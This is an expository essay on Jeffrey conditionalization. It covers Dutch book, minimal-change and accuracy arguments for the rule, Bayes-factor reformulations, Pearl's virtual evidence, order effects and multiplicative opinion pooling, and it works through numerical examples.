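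Gallow notes that this argument must also assume that a way of updating that would lose money if the second stage followed is irrational even when there is no second stage. The listener to the Shakespeare record, for example, may never find out who was reading. The argument is also an odd one for a radical probabilist to rely on, since it defends learning without certainty by supposing that certainty comes later. Armendt's version avoids that supposition, but both versions require the bookie to know in advance which partition the experience will affect.

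### What else might have happened

Gallow's main objection is that these arguments make the right response to an experience depend on which other experiences were possible. In his example, an object in a room is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. You have a credence of 1/3 in each, so your credence that the object is green is 2/3, as is your credence that it is a sphere. You will either glimpse the object in dim light or brush it with your hand in the dark. A glimpse suggesting green would raise your credence in green to 5/6, and a touch suggesting a sphere would raise your credence in a sphere to 5/6. By Jeffrey's rule, either experience would raise your credence in a green sphere from 1/3 to 5/12.

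A truthful friend tells you that you will become more confident either that an object is green or that it is spherical. If you plan to follow Jeffrey's rule whichever happens, you will sell a ticket that pays $1 if the object is a green sphere for $0.33 now and buy it back for $0.42 later. A bookie who knows only what your friend told you can therefore guarantee that you lose about eight cents.

But the friend might have said that you would become more confident of either green or blue. All the possible experiences would then concern one partition, and Skyrms's argument would apply to anyone who *didn't* follow Jeffrey's rule, provided that they were later told the colour. If the friend had said "cubical or spherical", the same would hold for touching the object. Avoiding sure losses therefore requires Jeffrey's rule after the glimpse in one situation and after the touch in another, but rules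 out using it for both when the friend says "green or spherical". The rule, as philosophers usually state it, depends only on the prior credences and the new credences in the cells. Gallow concludes that nobody can defend it by appealing to the irrationality of Dutch books over time, because anyone who accepts that premise has to reject the rule. He doesn't conclude that the rule is wrong, since there are other arguments for it.

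For ordinary conditionalization, defenders of Lewis can reply that a full description of an experience excludes every other experience, so the possible pieces of evidence always form a partition. Gallow answers that people don't learn such full descriptions. Someone who looks at the night sky may learn that Orion is visible without learning that exactly 1,157 stars are in view. The reply helps a defender of Jeffrey's rule even less, because that rule is meant for people who can't state exactly what they experienced.

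Jeffrey's own version of the rule can survive the example, because a follower of Jeffrey can deny that rigidity holds when the friend says "green or spherical". If the object is a green sphere, you might get either the glimpse or the touch. If it is a green cube, touching it probably wouldn't suggest a sphere, so you would be more likely to get the glimpse. A glimpse that suggests green is therefore some evidence for the cube, and your credence in a sphere, given green, should fall. The puzzle of the three prisoners has the same structure. This answer saves the rule but not the Dutch book argument for it, since the person must judge whether rigidity holds before they can tell which updates the bookie can punish.

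David Christensen rejects the betting premise, holding that someone who is open to a Dutch book over time may be rational. Jeffrey's reading of the ordinary Dutch book offers some support for this. The person with three incoherent tickets values one thing in two ways *at once*, whereas someone who values a bet at $0.80 today and $0.60 tomorrow may have changed their mind. The argument from Dutch books over time is most persuasive against a person who plans the change in advance and can give no reason for it.

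### The smallest change

Other arguments start from the idea that people should change their opinions no more than their evidence requires. Suppose there are three possible worlds. Two are in E, with credences of 0.01 and 0.09, and the third is outside E, with a credence of 0.90. An experience raises the credence in E from 0.10 to 0.50. Jeffrey's rule multiplies both credences in E by five, giving 0.05 and 0.45. Many other pairs of numbers also add up to 0.50, so the question is whether Jeffrey's pair is in some sense the closest to the original pair.

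Diaconis and Zabell proved (Theorem 5.1) that Jeffrey's rule keeps credences as close to the old ones as the new constraints allow, on three common measures of distance. *Variation distance* is half the sum of the sizes of the changes in the credences of worlds, *Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of the credences, and the third measure is the added information that van Fraassen used in the Judy Benjamin problem. On the last two, Jeffrey's rule gives the only closest credences. On variation distance it ties with others. If the credence in a proposition rises, for example, any way of dividing the new total among its worlds that lowers no world's credence is equally close.

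Theorem 6.1 extends the result to infinite sets of possibilities and to a large class of measures, each based on a convex function of the ratio of new to old credence. Because the function is convex, the measure is smallest when every world within a cell has the same ratio. This condition is equivalent to rigidity, so all these measures lead to Jeffrey's rule.

Diaconis and Zabell call this approach "mechanical updating", because the person doesn't ask whether their conditional credences have changed. Jeffrey denied that closeness justified his rule, and the cloth example shows why. With the cells "violet" and "not violet", rigidity fails, so his formula gives the wrong credence for green, and choosing the credences closest to the old ones gives the same wrong result.

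The answer also depends on the measure when an experience affects more than one partition. In an example from Diaconis and Zabell, someone considers two yes-or-no questions and gives each of the four combinations of answers a credence of 1/4. Evidence then raises their credence in "yes" to 2/3 for each question.

| | Both yes | Only the first yes | Only the second yes | Both no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
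| Least added information | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Least variation distance | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

Only the first solution keeps the two questions independent. Diaconis and Zabell advised "considerable caution" toward any claim that minimizing added information is the only correct way to revise probabilities.

### Accuracy and a rival rule

Accuracy arguments appeal to closeness to the truth rather than to the risk of losing money. Perfectly accurate credences give 1 to the actual world and 0 to every other. One can measure inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each credence and its perfect value, then adding the squares. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, used measures of this kind to argue for coherence and for ordinary conditionalization. They then asked what a person should do when an experience fixes new credences in the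 cells of a partition. Their answer is to choose, from all the credences that fit the new cell values, those with the smallest expected inaccuracy, calculated with the person's *old* credences.

This leads to a rival to Jeffrey's rule that adds the same amount to the credence of every world in a cell, whereas Jeffrey's rule multiplies each credence by the same factor. If an equal reduction would push a world's credence below 0, that world gets 0, and the other worlds in the cell share the rest of the reduction. In the three-world example, the credence in E must rise by 0.40, so each of the two worlds in E gains 0.20.

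| | Old credence | Jeffrey's rule | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world in E | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Second world in E | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| World outside E | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variation distance from old credences | | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Added information | | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Expected squared error | | 0.473 | 0.422 |
| Expected logarithmic error | | 0.726 | 0.751 |

The rival rule does better on squared error because the expected squared error of new credences equals a constant plus the sum of the squared changes from the old ones. One large change adds more to this sum than two moderate ones, so the rival rule raises the credence in each world by 0.20 instead of raising the first by 0.04 and the second by 0.36. But this takes the second world from nine times as likely as the first to only about 1.4 times as likely, although the person has learned nothing that distinguishes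 the two.

Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, shows how bad the rival rule's results can be. Someone is almost sure that a car behind a door is blue, has a credence of 0.0005 that ghosts exist, and regards the two questions as unrelated. The door opens, and their credence that the car is red jumps from 0.05 to 0.99. The rival rule divides this increase equally between the red-car world with ghosts and the one without, so their credence in ghosts rises to about 0.47. Under Jeffrey's rule it stays at 0.0005, as it would if they had become certain that the car was red and conditionalized.

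The rival's answer also depends on how finely the person divides the possibilities. If they distinguish nine kinds of ghost, of which at most one exists, then nine of the ten worlds with a red car contain ghosts. Seeing the car would then raise their credence in ghosts to about 0.85.

Levinstein's second example involves only ordinary possibilities. Someone has a credence of 0.43 that a president will win re-election, but only 0.25 if unemployment rises. They become 0.98 confident that unemployment will rise. Jeffrey's rule lowers their credence in re-election to about 0.25, while the rival rule raises it slightly, to 0.44.

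Leitgeb and Pettigrew had themselves noted some odd features of their rule. For example, using it to raise the credence in E to 1 doesn't generally give the same result as conditionalizing on E. They explained that conditionalization applies when someone rules out every world outside E, whereas their rule applies when someone keeps all the worlds in play and changes only how likely they are. They also saw it as an advantage that their rule can raise a credence from 0. On their account, Jeffrey's rule and theirs solve different problems, because rigidity is an extra constraint that a person may or may not accept. For someone who accepts it, only the credences given by Jeffrey's rule qualify, so nothing is left to minimize.

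Levinstein thinks this concedes too much. If accuracy is the basic aim, a person who expects certain credences to be more accurate shouldn't reject them just to preserve old conditional probabilities. Levinstein therefore blames squared error and recommends a *logarithmic* measure, which defines a person's error as the negative logarithm of the credence they gave to the actual world. Minimizing the expected value of this error yields Jeffrey's rule, as the last row of the table illustrates.

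The dispute is a problem for anyone who hopes that accuracy alone will settle how to update, since the result depends on the choice of measure. *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* (2021) goes further, arguing that no measure in the literature supports proofs of both coherence and conditionalization, which conflicts with what Leitgeb and Pettigrew claim for squared error. The dispute affects Jeffrey's position less, because a person who judges that the colour of a car has no bearing on ghosts has an opinion about the evidence and doesn't need a measure of error to justify keeping the two questions separate.

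### Changing what counts as accurate

Park (2025), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization and Value Changes*, tries to derive Jeffrey's rule from accuracy without depending on a particular measure of accuracy. He extends Gallow's proposal for ordinary conditionalization, on which experience first changes how much a person cares about accuracy in various worlds, which then changes their credences. When an experience affects a partition, the person gives each cell a weight and multiplies the accuracy score in every world by the weight of its cell. They then adopt the credences with the highest expected weighted score, calculated with their old credences.

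In the three-world example, suppose the experience makes accuracy in the worlds in E count nine times as much as accuracy outside it. Weighting the old credences of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 this way gives 0.09, 0.81 and 0.90. Dividing each by their total, 1.80, gives 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, the credences Jeffrey's rule recommends. Maximizing the weighted score under the old credences is the same as maximizing the ordinary score under these new ones. The argument therefore works for any measure that is *strictly proper*, meaning that every coherent person expects their own credences to score better than any others. Squared error is strictly proper, so Park can use the measure that led Leitgeb and Pettigrew to the rival rule.

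One of the two difficulties Park discusses is that the person could apply the same weights again after updating. The first update raises their credence in E from 0.50 to 0.90. A second would raise it to 0.988, and further repetitions would push it towards certainty, with no new evidence. Park replies that the new credences already reflect the experience, so using the weights again would count it twice, and that the person should return to the unweighted measure after updating. This seems right, and a follower of Jeffrey's rule must also avoid such double counting.

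The second difficulty is more serious. Critics may say that experience changes credences directly and ask why the weights should match that change. Park admits he has no answer that would fully persuade them, but claims the argument at least shows that the update should be rigid. Yet the argument assumes rigidity from the start by giving every world in a cell the same weight. If weights could vary within a cell, the same reasoning would support any update that gave no credence to a world that previously had none. Someone who wonders whether candlelight has changed the chance of selling violet cloth would have to settle that before choosing the weights.

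### When the rule leads to the wrong strain

Even if no other rule is better than Jeffrey's in theory, following it might lead people to false conclusions in practice. *Jeffrey Conditionalization* (Trpin 2019) describes a microbiologist, Freya, who knows that a sample contains either strain A or strain B. A characteristic is present in 75 per cent of the parts of any sample of strain A, and in every part of any sample of strain B. She starts with a credence of 0.5 in each strain. She inspects 40 different parts, and each time becomes 0.7 confident that the characteristic is present in that part. If she updates by Jeffrey's rule, she ends up about 0.99 confident that the sample is strain A, when it is in fact strain B.

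The first inspection shows how this happens. Beforehand, her credence that the characteristic is present is (0.5 × 0.75) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.875. If it is present, the probability of strain A is 0.375/0.875, or about 0.43. If it is absent, strain A is certain. The inspection lowers her credence in the characteristic to 0.7, so her new credence in strain A is (0.7 × 0.43) + (0.3 × 1) = 0.60. Her credence in strain A rises again at every later inspection, because she always expects the characteristic with a credence of at least 0.75 and then lowers it to 0.7. Her starting point makes little difference. If she begins 0.99 confident of strain B, two inspections bring her credence in strain A up to 0.47.

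Trpin proves that Freya will end up favouring strain B only if her credence in the characteristic is regularly above 0.875. Even if it is 0.9 each time, her credence in strain B settles at only 0.6, because at that value she already expects the characteristic to degree 0.9 before looking. Another of Trpin's cases has five strains, with the characteristic in 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of their parts. Freya's sample always has it, and her credence that it is present alternates between 0.9 and 0.6. After 250 inspections she is about 0.99 confident of the 75 per cent strain, because 0.75 is the average of 0.9 and 0.6.

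Trpin regards the evidence in these cases as not misleading, because Freya is always more confident of the truth about each part than of its negation. Trpin therefore concludes that a rational person in such a situation shouldn't use Jeffrey's rule. But Freya's first look lowered her credence that the characteristic was present from 0.875 to 0.7. Forty observations that all count against something true are misleading in the sense that matters here, even if none of them takes her credence in it below one half.

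It is also hard to blame the rule. If Freya has a credence of 0.7 in the characteristic and judges that rigidity holds, coherence requires her credence in strain A to be 0.60. To avoid this result, she would have to give up rigidity or her credence of 0.7, and the 0.7 is more doubtful. That credence might be right for someone who began with no idea whether the characteristic was present, but Freya had good reason to expect it.

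Suppose instead that each look favours presence over absence by 7 to 3, and that Freya combines this with what she already thought. Her odds on the characteristic were 7 to 1 before the first look, so they become 49 to 3, a credence of about 0.94. Each look now multiplies her odds on strain B against strain A by 0.7/0.6, and after 40 looks she is about 0.998 confident of strain B. Trpin lists a reply of this sort as one way to block the problem. On this reply, a Bayesian's observations should depend on the theories she already accepts.

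## What fixes the new probabilities, and does order matter?

Jeffrey's rule could not have corrected Freya's credence of 0.7 in the characteristic, because the person using the rule has to supply the new credences in the cells.

Isaac Levi objected in *Probability Kinematics* (1967) that the rule leaves open what an experience gives a person reason to believe. Suppose two people look at the same cloth by the same candle, and one becomes 0.70 confident that it is green while the other becomes 0.07 confident. If rigidity holds for both, each can apply Jeffrey's formula without error. Jeffrey replied in *Dracula Meets Wolfman* (1970), and Diaconis and Zabell judged Levi "thoroughly rebutted".

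This complaint doesn't favour ordinary conditionalization, which has a similar gap. That rule doesn't determine when to become certain, so a person who becomes certain from across a dark room that the cloth is green can still follow it perfectly. However, when a person conditionalizes on a description of how the cloth looked, their prior credences determine how strongly that look favours green. With Jeffrey's rule, the person weighs the look against their earlier opinions before applying the formula, so nobody can tell from the resulting 0.70 how much of it came from seeing the cloth by candlelight.

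### What the look contributed

Carnap raised this last point in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. As Wagner explains, Carnap saw that a new cell probability depends on all the evidence behind the old one as well as on the new experience. To find what the experience itself contributed, we have to remove the influence of the old probability from the new one.

The standard way to do this is to compare odds. The *Bayes factor* for one cell against another is the new odds between them divided by the old odds. In the cloth example, the odds on green against violet went from 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 to 0.70/0.05 = 14, so the Bayes factor is 14/0.75, or about 18.7. For blue against violet it is about 6.7.

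Suppose a second person sees the same cloth by the same candle, but already had a credence of 0.80 that it was violet, perhaps because the shop sells mostly violet cloth. If the look is the same evidence for both people, we can multiply the second person's old credences by the same factors and divide each result by their total, 3.33.

| Colour | First person, before | First person, after | Factor against violet | Second person, before | Second person, after |
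|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 18.7 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 6.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

After the same look, one person is almost sure that the cloth is not violet, while the other has a credence of about one in four that it is. If the second person had copied the first person's credences of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, they would have ignored what they knew about the shop.

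The philosopher Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's rule along these lines in 1978. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Jeffrey Pooling* (2025) gives a simplified version for a proposition E and its negation. Each experience has a number β. The person multiplies their odds on E by β, then applies Jeffrey's rule to the result. If β is 1, the experience has no bearing on E. Field used a logarithm of β, so that the numbers for different experiences are added instead of multiplied. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had also used the logarithm of the Bayes factor at Bletchley Park during the Second World War to measure the weight of evidence.

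### Repeated glances

Field interpreted his number as the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating the same stimulus could then make a person nearly certain, which it should not do. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.50 that an animal in a hedge is a fox, and a glimpse of its dim shape has a Bayes factor of 2. One glimpse raises the credence to 0.67. If the person looks away and back and sees exactly the same thing, the credence rises to 0.80. A third glimpse raises it to 0.89, and after ten it exceeds 0.999.

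Petersen's *Comments on Carl Wagner’s Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity* (2008) quotes Wagner's answer that "we learn nothing new from repeated glances", so every Bayes factor after the first should be 1. On this view, a Bayes factor measures what a person learned, not the visual stimulus they received. Wagner thinks Garber's example led philosophers to neglect Field's mathematics, which doesn't depend on Field's claim about stimuli.

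The answer is right, but it makes the Bayes factor depend on more than the experience. The factor for a second glimpse is how much more likely that glimpse was if the animal is a fox than if it isn't, *given what the first glimpse showed*. From the same spot in the same light, the second glimpse would probably look the same either way, so the factor is close to 1. From the other side of the hedge, it might be close to 2 again. The factor leaves out the person's prior credence in a fox, but it still depends on their other beliefs, such as whether the two glimpses are independent.

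Petersen doubts that this notion of learning matches the ordinary one, and cites an example from Frank Döring. One person is nearly sure that a shirt is blue, and another thinks this very unlikely. Both glimpse it under a neon light, and it looks the same bluish green to both. The first becomes less confident that it is blue and the second more confident, so their Bayes factors differ, and on Wagner's account they did not learn the same thing. Petersen distinguishes two ways of ignoring where someone started. We can measure how far they moved or how hard something pushed them, and the same push can move people of different weights different distances.

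A finer partition removes most of the difficulty. Suppose the cells are blue, turquoise and some other colour, and for both people the evidence from the look supports them in the ratio 4 to 12 to 1.

| Colour | Factor | First person, before | First person, after | Second person, before | Second person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Turquoise | 12 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
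| Other | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Both people have the same Bayes factors, yet the probability of blue falls for one and rises for the other. Their factors for "blue" against "not blue" differ because "not blue" contained different proportions of turquoise and other colours for each of them. The example therefore doesn't show that people with the same experience must have different Bayes factors, but it does show that we need to choose the cells carefully before comparing the factors.

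Bayes factors also help with a puzzle from Skyrms. If someone glimpses a crow in the dark and the poor light leaves them with a low credence that it is black, Jeffrey's rule will lower their credence that all crows are black. Skyrms pointed out that he could then disconfirm many theories just by going out at night.

Suppose the person has a credence of 0.80 that all crows are black, and thinks any given crow has a 0.75 chance of being black if they are not all black. Their credence that the next crow is black is then 0.95. If a dim glimpse leads them to lower this to 0.70, their credence that all crows are black falls to 0.59. But if the bird looked much as any dark object would, the glimpse slightly favours black. With a Bayes factor of 1.1, their credence that this crow is black rises to 0.954, and their credence that all crows are black rises slightly, to 0.804. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey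 Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, proposes this kind of answer. The person who drops to 0.70 has made Freya's mistake of treating a weak observation as if it replaced everything they knew before.

### What does "80 per cent" mean?

The same ambiguity arises when uncertain evidence comes as a number. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.20 in a proposition E and receives a report that puts it at 80 per cent. They could set their credence in E to 0.80, which is the input Jeffrey's formula requires. Or they could treat the report as evidence that is four times as likely if E is true as if it is false, since 0.80/0.20 = 4. Their odds on E then rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and their credence becomes 0.50. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced this second method, known as *virtual evidence*. The person imagines an extra event whose probability depends only on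 whether E is true, and conditionalizes on it.

| Credence in E before the report | After setting it to 0.80 | After multiplying the odds by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Setting the credence discards the prior on the cells, so everyone ends up at 0.80 regardless of what they thought before. Only their credences conditional on each cell stay the same. Multiplying the odds makes the result depend on the prior, and the two methods agree only when the prior is 0.50.

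*Evidence or Marginal?* (Spyra 2026), a paper on artificial neurons that store probability distributions, proves that each method is the exact answer to a different question. Both leave the credences conditional on the cells unchanged, so both satisfy rigidity. We can also convert one kind of input into the other. Starting from a credence of 0.20, moving to 0.80 is the same as multiplying the odds by 16, and multiplying the odds by 4 is the same as moving to 0.50. The choice between the methods therefore depends on the report, not on which rule is more rational.

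If a doctor knows that 20 per cent of similar patients have a disease, examines this patient, and concludes that the probability is 80 per cent, that figure includes the base rate. Someone who then multiplies their own odds by 4, the ratio of 80 to 20, counts the base rate twice. But if 80 per cent is the reliability of a test, setting the credence to 0.80 ignores the base rate. In the hit-and-run cab problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised, 80 per cent is the witness's reliability, so the correct calculation multiplies the odds on a blue cab by 4.

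The two readings differ most when a report contains no information. In Spyra's example, a neuron has lost one of its two inputs, and a flat distribution replaces it. If the flat distribution is virtual evidence, it favours no value, so the neuron relies on what its surviving input implies. Jeffrey's reading makes every value of the missing input equally probable, even if the surviving input shows that some are much likelier. Someone with a credence of 0.05 in E who hears "I have no idea, fifty-fifty" should usually stay at 0.05, as the virtual-evidence reading implies.

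*Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative*, by Di Lavore, Román and Széles (2025), works through a medical case. One third of patients have an illness. A test comes back positive for three quarters of those who have it and half of those who don't. The result is unclear, positive with a strength of 75 per cent. A clearly positive result would give the illness a probability of 3/7, and a clearly negative one 1/5.

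On Jeffrey's interpretation, the patient's probability of illness is (3/4 × 3/7) + (1/4 × 1/5) = 13/35, or about 0.371. Pearl's interpretation starts from the prior odds on a positive result, which are 7 to 5. The unclear reading triples them to 21 to 5, so the probability of illness is (21/26 × 3/7) + (5/26 × 1/5) = 5/13, or about 0.385.

The two figures are close because a positive result was likely from the start. Suppose instead that the illness affects 1 per cent of people and that the test is right 99 per cent of the time for both the ill and the healthy. A positive result then has a prior probability of only about 0.02, and the probability of illness given a positive result is 0.50. With the same unclear reading, the probability of illness is about 0.375 by Jeffrey's method and about 0.03 by Pearl's. Pearl's method is right when a smudge on a test strip looks positive to a reader who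 doesn't know the base rates. Jeffrey's is right for someone who has taken everything into account, including how rare positive results are, and is still 75 per cent sure that this one is positive.

### Four suspects

Ordinary conditionalization gives the same result whichever of two facts a person learns first. With Jeffrey's rule, the order sometimes matters. Diaconis and Zabell give an example in which it doesn't. One of four defendants is a thief, and each is equally likely to be guilty. Evidence then makes it 0.8 probable that the thief is left-handed, and further evidence makes it 0.7 probable that the thief is a woman.

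| | Left-handed woman | Left-handed man | Right-handed woman | Right-handed man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After handedness only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After handedness, then sex | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| After sex only | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| After sex, then handedness | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The two orders agree because the evidence about each question leaves the credences about the other unchanged. The credence that the thief is a woman is still 0.50 after the evidence about handedness, and the credence that the thief is left-handed is still 0.50 after the evidence about sex. Diaconis and Zabell call two partitions *Jeffrey independent*, for particular new credences, if updating on either partition leaves the credences in the other's cells unchanged. They proved that updating in either order gives the same result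 exactly when the partitions are Jeffrey independent.

Partitions that are independent in the ordinary sense are Jeffrey independent whatever the new credences are. Dependent partitions violate Jeffrey independence for some new credences but can satisfy it for others, as in Diaconis and Zabell's example with three cells in each partition.

Wagner discusses a case, which Jeffrey had published, where order matters. It has four worlds with credences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. We can retell it with the same suspects, starting from unequal credences. In each order, the person sets the credence that the thief is left-handed to 0.50 and the credence that the thief is a woman to 0.50.

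| | Left-handed woman | Left-handed man | Right-handed woman | Right-handed man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| After handedness, then sex | 0.184 | 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.196 |
| After sex, then handedness | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.214 |

The credence that the thief is a woman starts at 0.50, so the evidence about sex changes nothing if it comes first. If it comes second, the evidence about handedness has already lowered this credence to 0.452, because most of the women are right-handed, and the evidence about sex raises it back to 0.50.

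Wagner traces the worry about such cases to two assumptions. He accepts the first, that the same learning in a different order should lead to the same credences. He calls the second, that people learn the same thing when they end up with the same credences in the cells, "profoundly mistaken". In the example, evidence about sex that leaves the credence at 0.50 has a Bayes factor of 1, whereas evidence that raises it from 0.452 to 0.50 has a factor of 23/19, or about 1.21. So a person who reverses the order while keeping the cell credences at 0.50 is updating on different evidence.

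If we keep the Bayes factors the same, the order makes no difference. The evidence about sex first multiplies the odds on a woman by 1.21, raising that credence to 0.548. The evidence about handedness then multiplies the odds on left-handedness by 7/3. The result is 0.184, 0.304, 0.316 and 0.196, the same as when handedness came first.

### Equal factors, equal results

Two Jeffrey updates on different partitions lead to the same posterior in either order if the Bayes factors between the cells of each partition are the same in both orders. Field found this general result, and Wagner extended it. Updating on one partition multiplies the credence in each world by a factor for its cell, and updating on the other multiplies it again by a second factor. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, and dividing by the total afterwards doesn't affect the proportions, so the posterior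 is the same either way.

Wagner also proved the converse, that equal results require equal factors, under the mild condition that for any two cells of one partition, some cell of the other overlaps with both. Pettigrew and Weisberg's proof shows why. The evidence about sex multiplies by the same number your credence that someone is a left-handed woman and your credence that she is a right-handed woman, so any change in the odds between them comes from the evidence about handedness. If both orders end with the same odds, the evidence about handedness must have had the same factor in both. The condition is needed because two updates on the *same* partition can have factors of 2 and 3 in one order and 6 and 1 in the other, and still give the same result.

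Jeffrey tried to simplify Field's method by describing evidence by the ratio of each cell's new probability to its old one. He mistakenly wrote that updates described this way would always commute. In the example, the evidence about sex, when it comes second, multiplies the probability of a woman by 21/19 and that of a man by 21/23. If we apply these ratios first, when both probabilities are 0.50, we get 0.553 and 0.457, which add up to more than 1. Arithmetic errors in Jeffrey's published table obscured the problem.

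In discussions with Wagner in the late 1990s, Jeffrey fixed this by dividing each probability by the total whenever the total was not 1. The two orders then agree again, but the ratios differ between them. With the evidence about sex first, the ratios become 23/21 and 19/21. Only the ratio of one to the other, the Bayes factor 23/19, is the same in both orders. Jeffrey never published the correction, so Wagner did. Wagner notes the irony that Jeffrey and Michael Hendrickson had already used the right description, in terms of Bayes factors, in a paper on pathology.

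A person may also be sure of their final credences but not of the factors. Suppose that, after hearing all the evidence, they have a credence of 0.50 that the thief is left-handed and 0.50 that the thief is a woman. If they update on handedness first, the update on sex then moves their credence that the thief is left-handed to 0.489. If they update on sex first, the update on handedness moves their credence that the thief is a woman to 0.452. Diaconis and Zabell show that if both orders give the intended credences in both partitions, the two orders agree on every other probability too. They conclude that non-commutativity "is not a real problem", since two updates that disagree cannot both match what the person now believes.

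Statisticians handle this situation with iterated proportional fitting, in which the person updates on the two partitions alternately until both sets of numbers hold. Here the credences converge to 0.19 for the left-handed woman, 0.31 for the left-handed man, 0.31 for the right-handed woman and 0.19 for the right-handed man. Of the credences that satisfy both sets of numbers, these add the least information to the original ones. The result is well defined, but a person who accepts it also has to judge that the association between handedness and sex in their original credences is still right.

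### Are they the same experiences?

Lange defends Jeffrey's rule without changing its inputs. He holds that reversing the order of two sets of cell credences doesn't thereby reverse the order of two experiences. Daniel Osherson gives an example that supports this. Suppose a look at the sky raises someone's credence in rain from 0.50 to 0.70. If they had first heard a forecast that lowered it to 0.30 and had still come out at 0.70 after looking, they must have seen a more threatening sky. Moving from 0.50 to 0.70 takes a Bayes factor of 7/3, while moving from 0.30 to 0.70 takes about 5.4. After the forecast, the original sky would have raised the credence only from 0.30 to 0.50.

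Some philosophers doubt that order should be irrelevant. Roger Rosenkrantz describes a child who has knocked over a jar of paint and wonders whether a spanking will follow. A scowl followed by good-natured laughter is reassuring, but laughter followed by a scowl is not. Lange replies that these are different pieces of evidence, not the same two pieces in a different order. Petersen thinks this is too simple, because one sequence could be a video of the other played backwards, with the same frames.

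Lange seems right about this case. The child learns *when* each expression appeared, and the order of events in the world is evidence about the parent's present mood. Someone who found two dated photographs of the parent should reach the same conclusion whichever they looked at first. Petersen contrasts the child's case with another of Döring's examples, in which investigators try to locate an explosion in an aeroplane by noting which rows of seats are intact. The seats don't change while the investigators walk around, so the order in which they notice the rows should make no difference.

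Lisa Cassell argues that Lange's defence doesn't rescue Jeffrey's framework in general. In ordinary conditionalization, the input is the proposition a person learns, and two such inputs always commute. On Lange's defence, the inputs to Jeffrey's rule are different, because the same cell credences can come from different experiences. Cassell concludes that either the framework is defective because its inputs don't commute, or the things that do commute are the wrong kind of input.

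Bayes factors answer the first half of the dilemma, since they are inputs and they commute. The second half is harder, because the example of repeated glances shows that a Bayes factor partly depends on what a person already believes. A factor of 18.7 for green over violet is a judgment about an experience in the light of other opinions, whereas "The cloth is green" is the same proposition for everyone who learns it. The same dependence underlies Jonathan Weisberg's dilemma about whether later evidence can undermine a Jeffrey update. Still, it would be a defect in Jeffrey's rule only if some other rule could do better for people who cannot state their evidence as a proposition.

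### Other people's opinions

The question of how to combine a probability with a prior also arises when the probability is someone else's opinion. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, a reader has a credence of 0.40 that Candidate X will win an election, then reads that a columnist they consider equally competent and well informed puts it at 0.80. One natural response is to split the difference at 0.60, then use Jeffrey's rule to update opinions on other matters, such as which party will win a majority. Pettigrew and Weisberg call this kind of two-step procedure *Jeffrey pooling*.

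The reader then reads a second column, about Y, a candidate for another seat. If the order of the columns shouldn't matter, splitting the difference is the wrong rule. Suppose the reader's credences are 0.3 that both candidates win, 0.1 that only X wins, 0.2 that only Y wins and 0.4 that neither does, and the second column gives Y a probability of 0.60. The reader ends with a credence of 0.59 in Y winning if they read about X first, and 0.63 if they read about Y first.

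Pettigrew and Weisberg show that *multiplicative pooling* avoids this. The reader multiplies their own odds by the columnist's, which here gives a credence of (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.73. After reading both columns, in either order, the reader has credences of 18/29, 4/29, 3/29 and 4/29 in the four combinations. For two cells, the rule is the same as Field's, with the columnist's odds of 4 to 1 in place of β. Pearl's virtual evidence also gives the same result if we treat the columnist's opinion as the report.

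Their main theorem is that, among rules that meet four conditions, only multiplicative pooling guarantees commutativity. First, if one person's credence in a proposition is 1/2, raising the other's must raise the result. Second, if both people regard the possibilities as equally likely, the possibilities must remain equally likely after pooling. Third, small changes in the opinions must not cause sudden jumps in the result. Fourth, swapping the two people's opinions must not change the result. Without the fourth condition, a reader who never changed their mind would also satisfy commutativity, since the order of the columns would make no difference to their opinion.

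Pettigrew and Weisberg do not recommend the rule for every occasion. Symmetry is inappropriate if one person knows more than the other, and order matters if a pundit, annoyed at being consulted second, gives a wild opinion. They also note that any pooling rule assumes that only the two credences matter. This assumption is the most doubtful part of the argument because it excludes facts about where the credences came from.

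Suppose ten candidates are running and neither the reader nor the columnist knows anything about them, so both have a credence of 0.10 that candidate X will win. Multiplicative pooling on the cells "X wins" and "X loses" gives (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.012. The reader becomes much more confident that X will lose, although neither had any evidence against X. Pooling over all ten candidates would leave the credence at 0.10.

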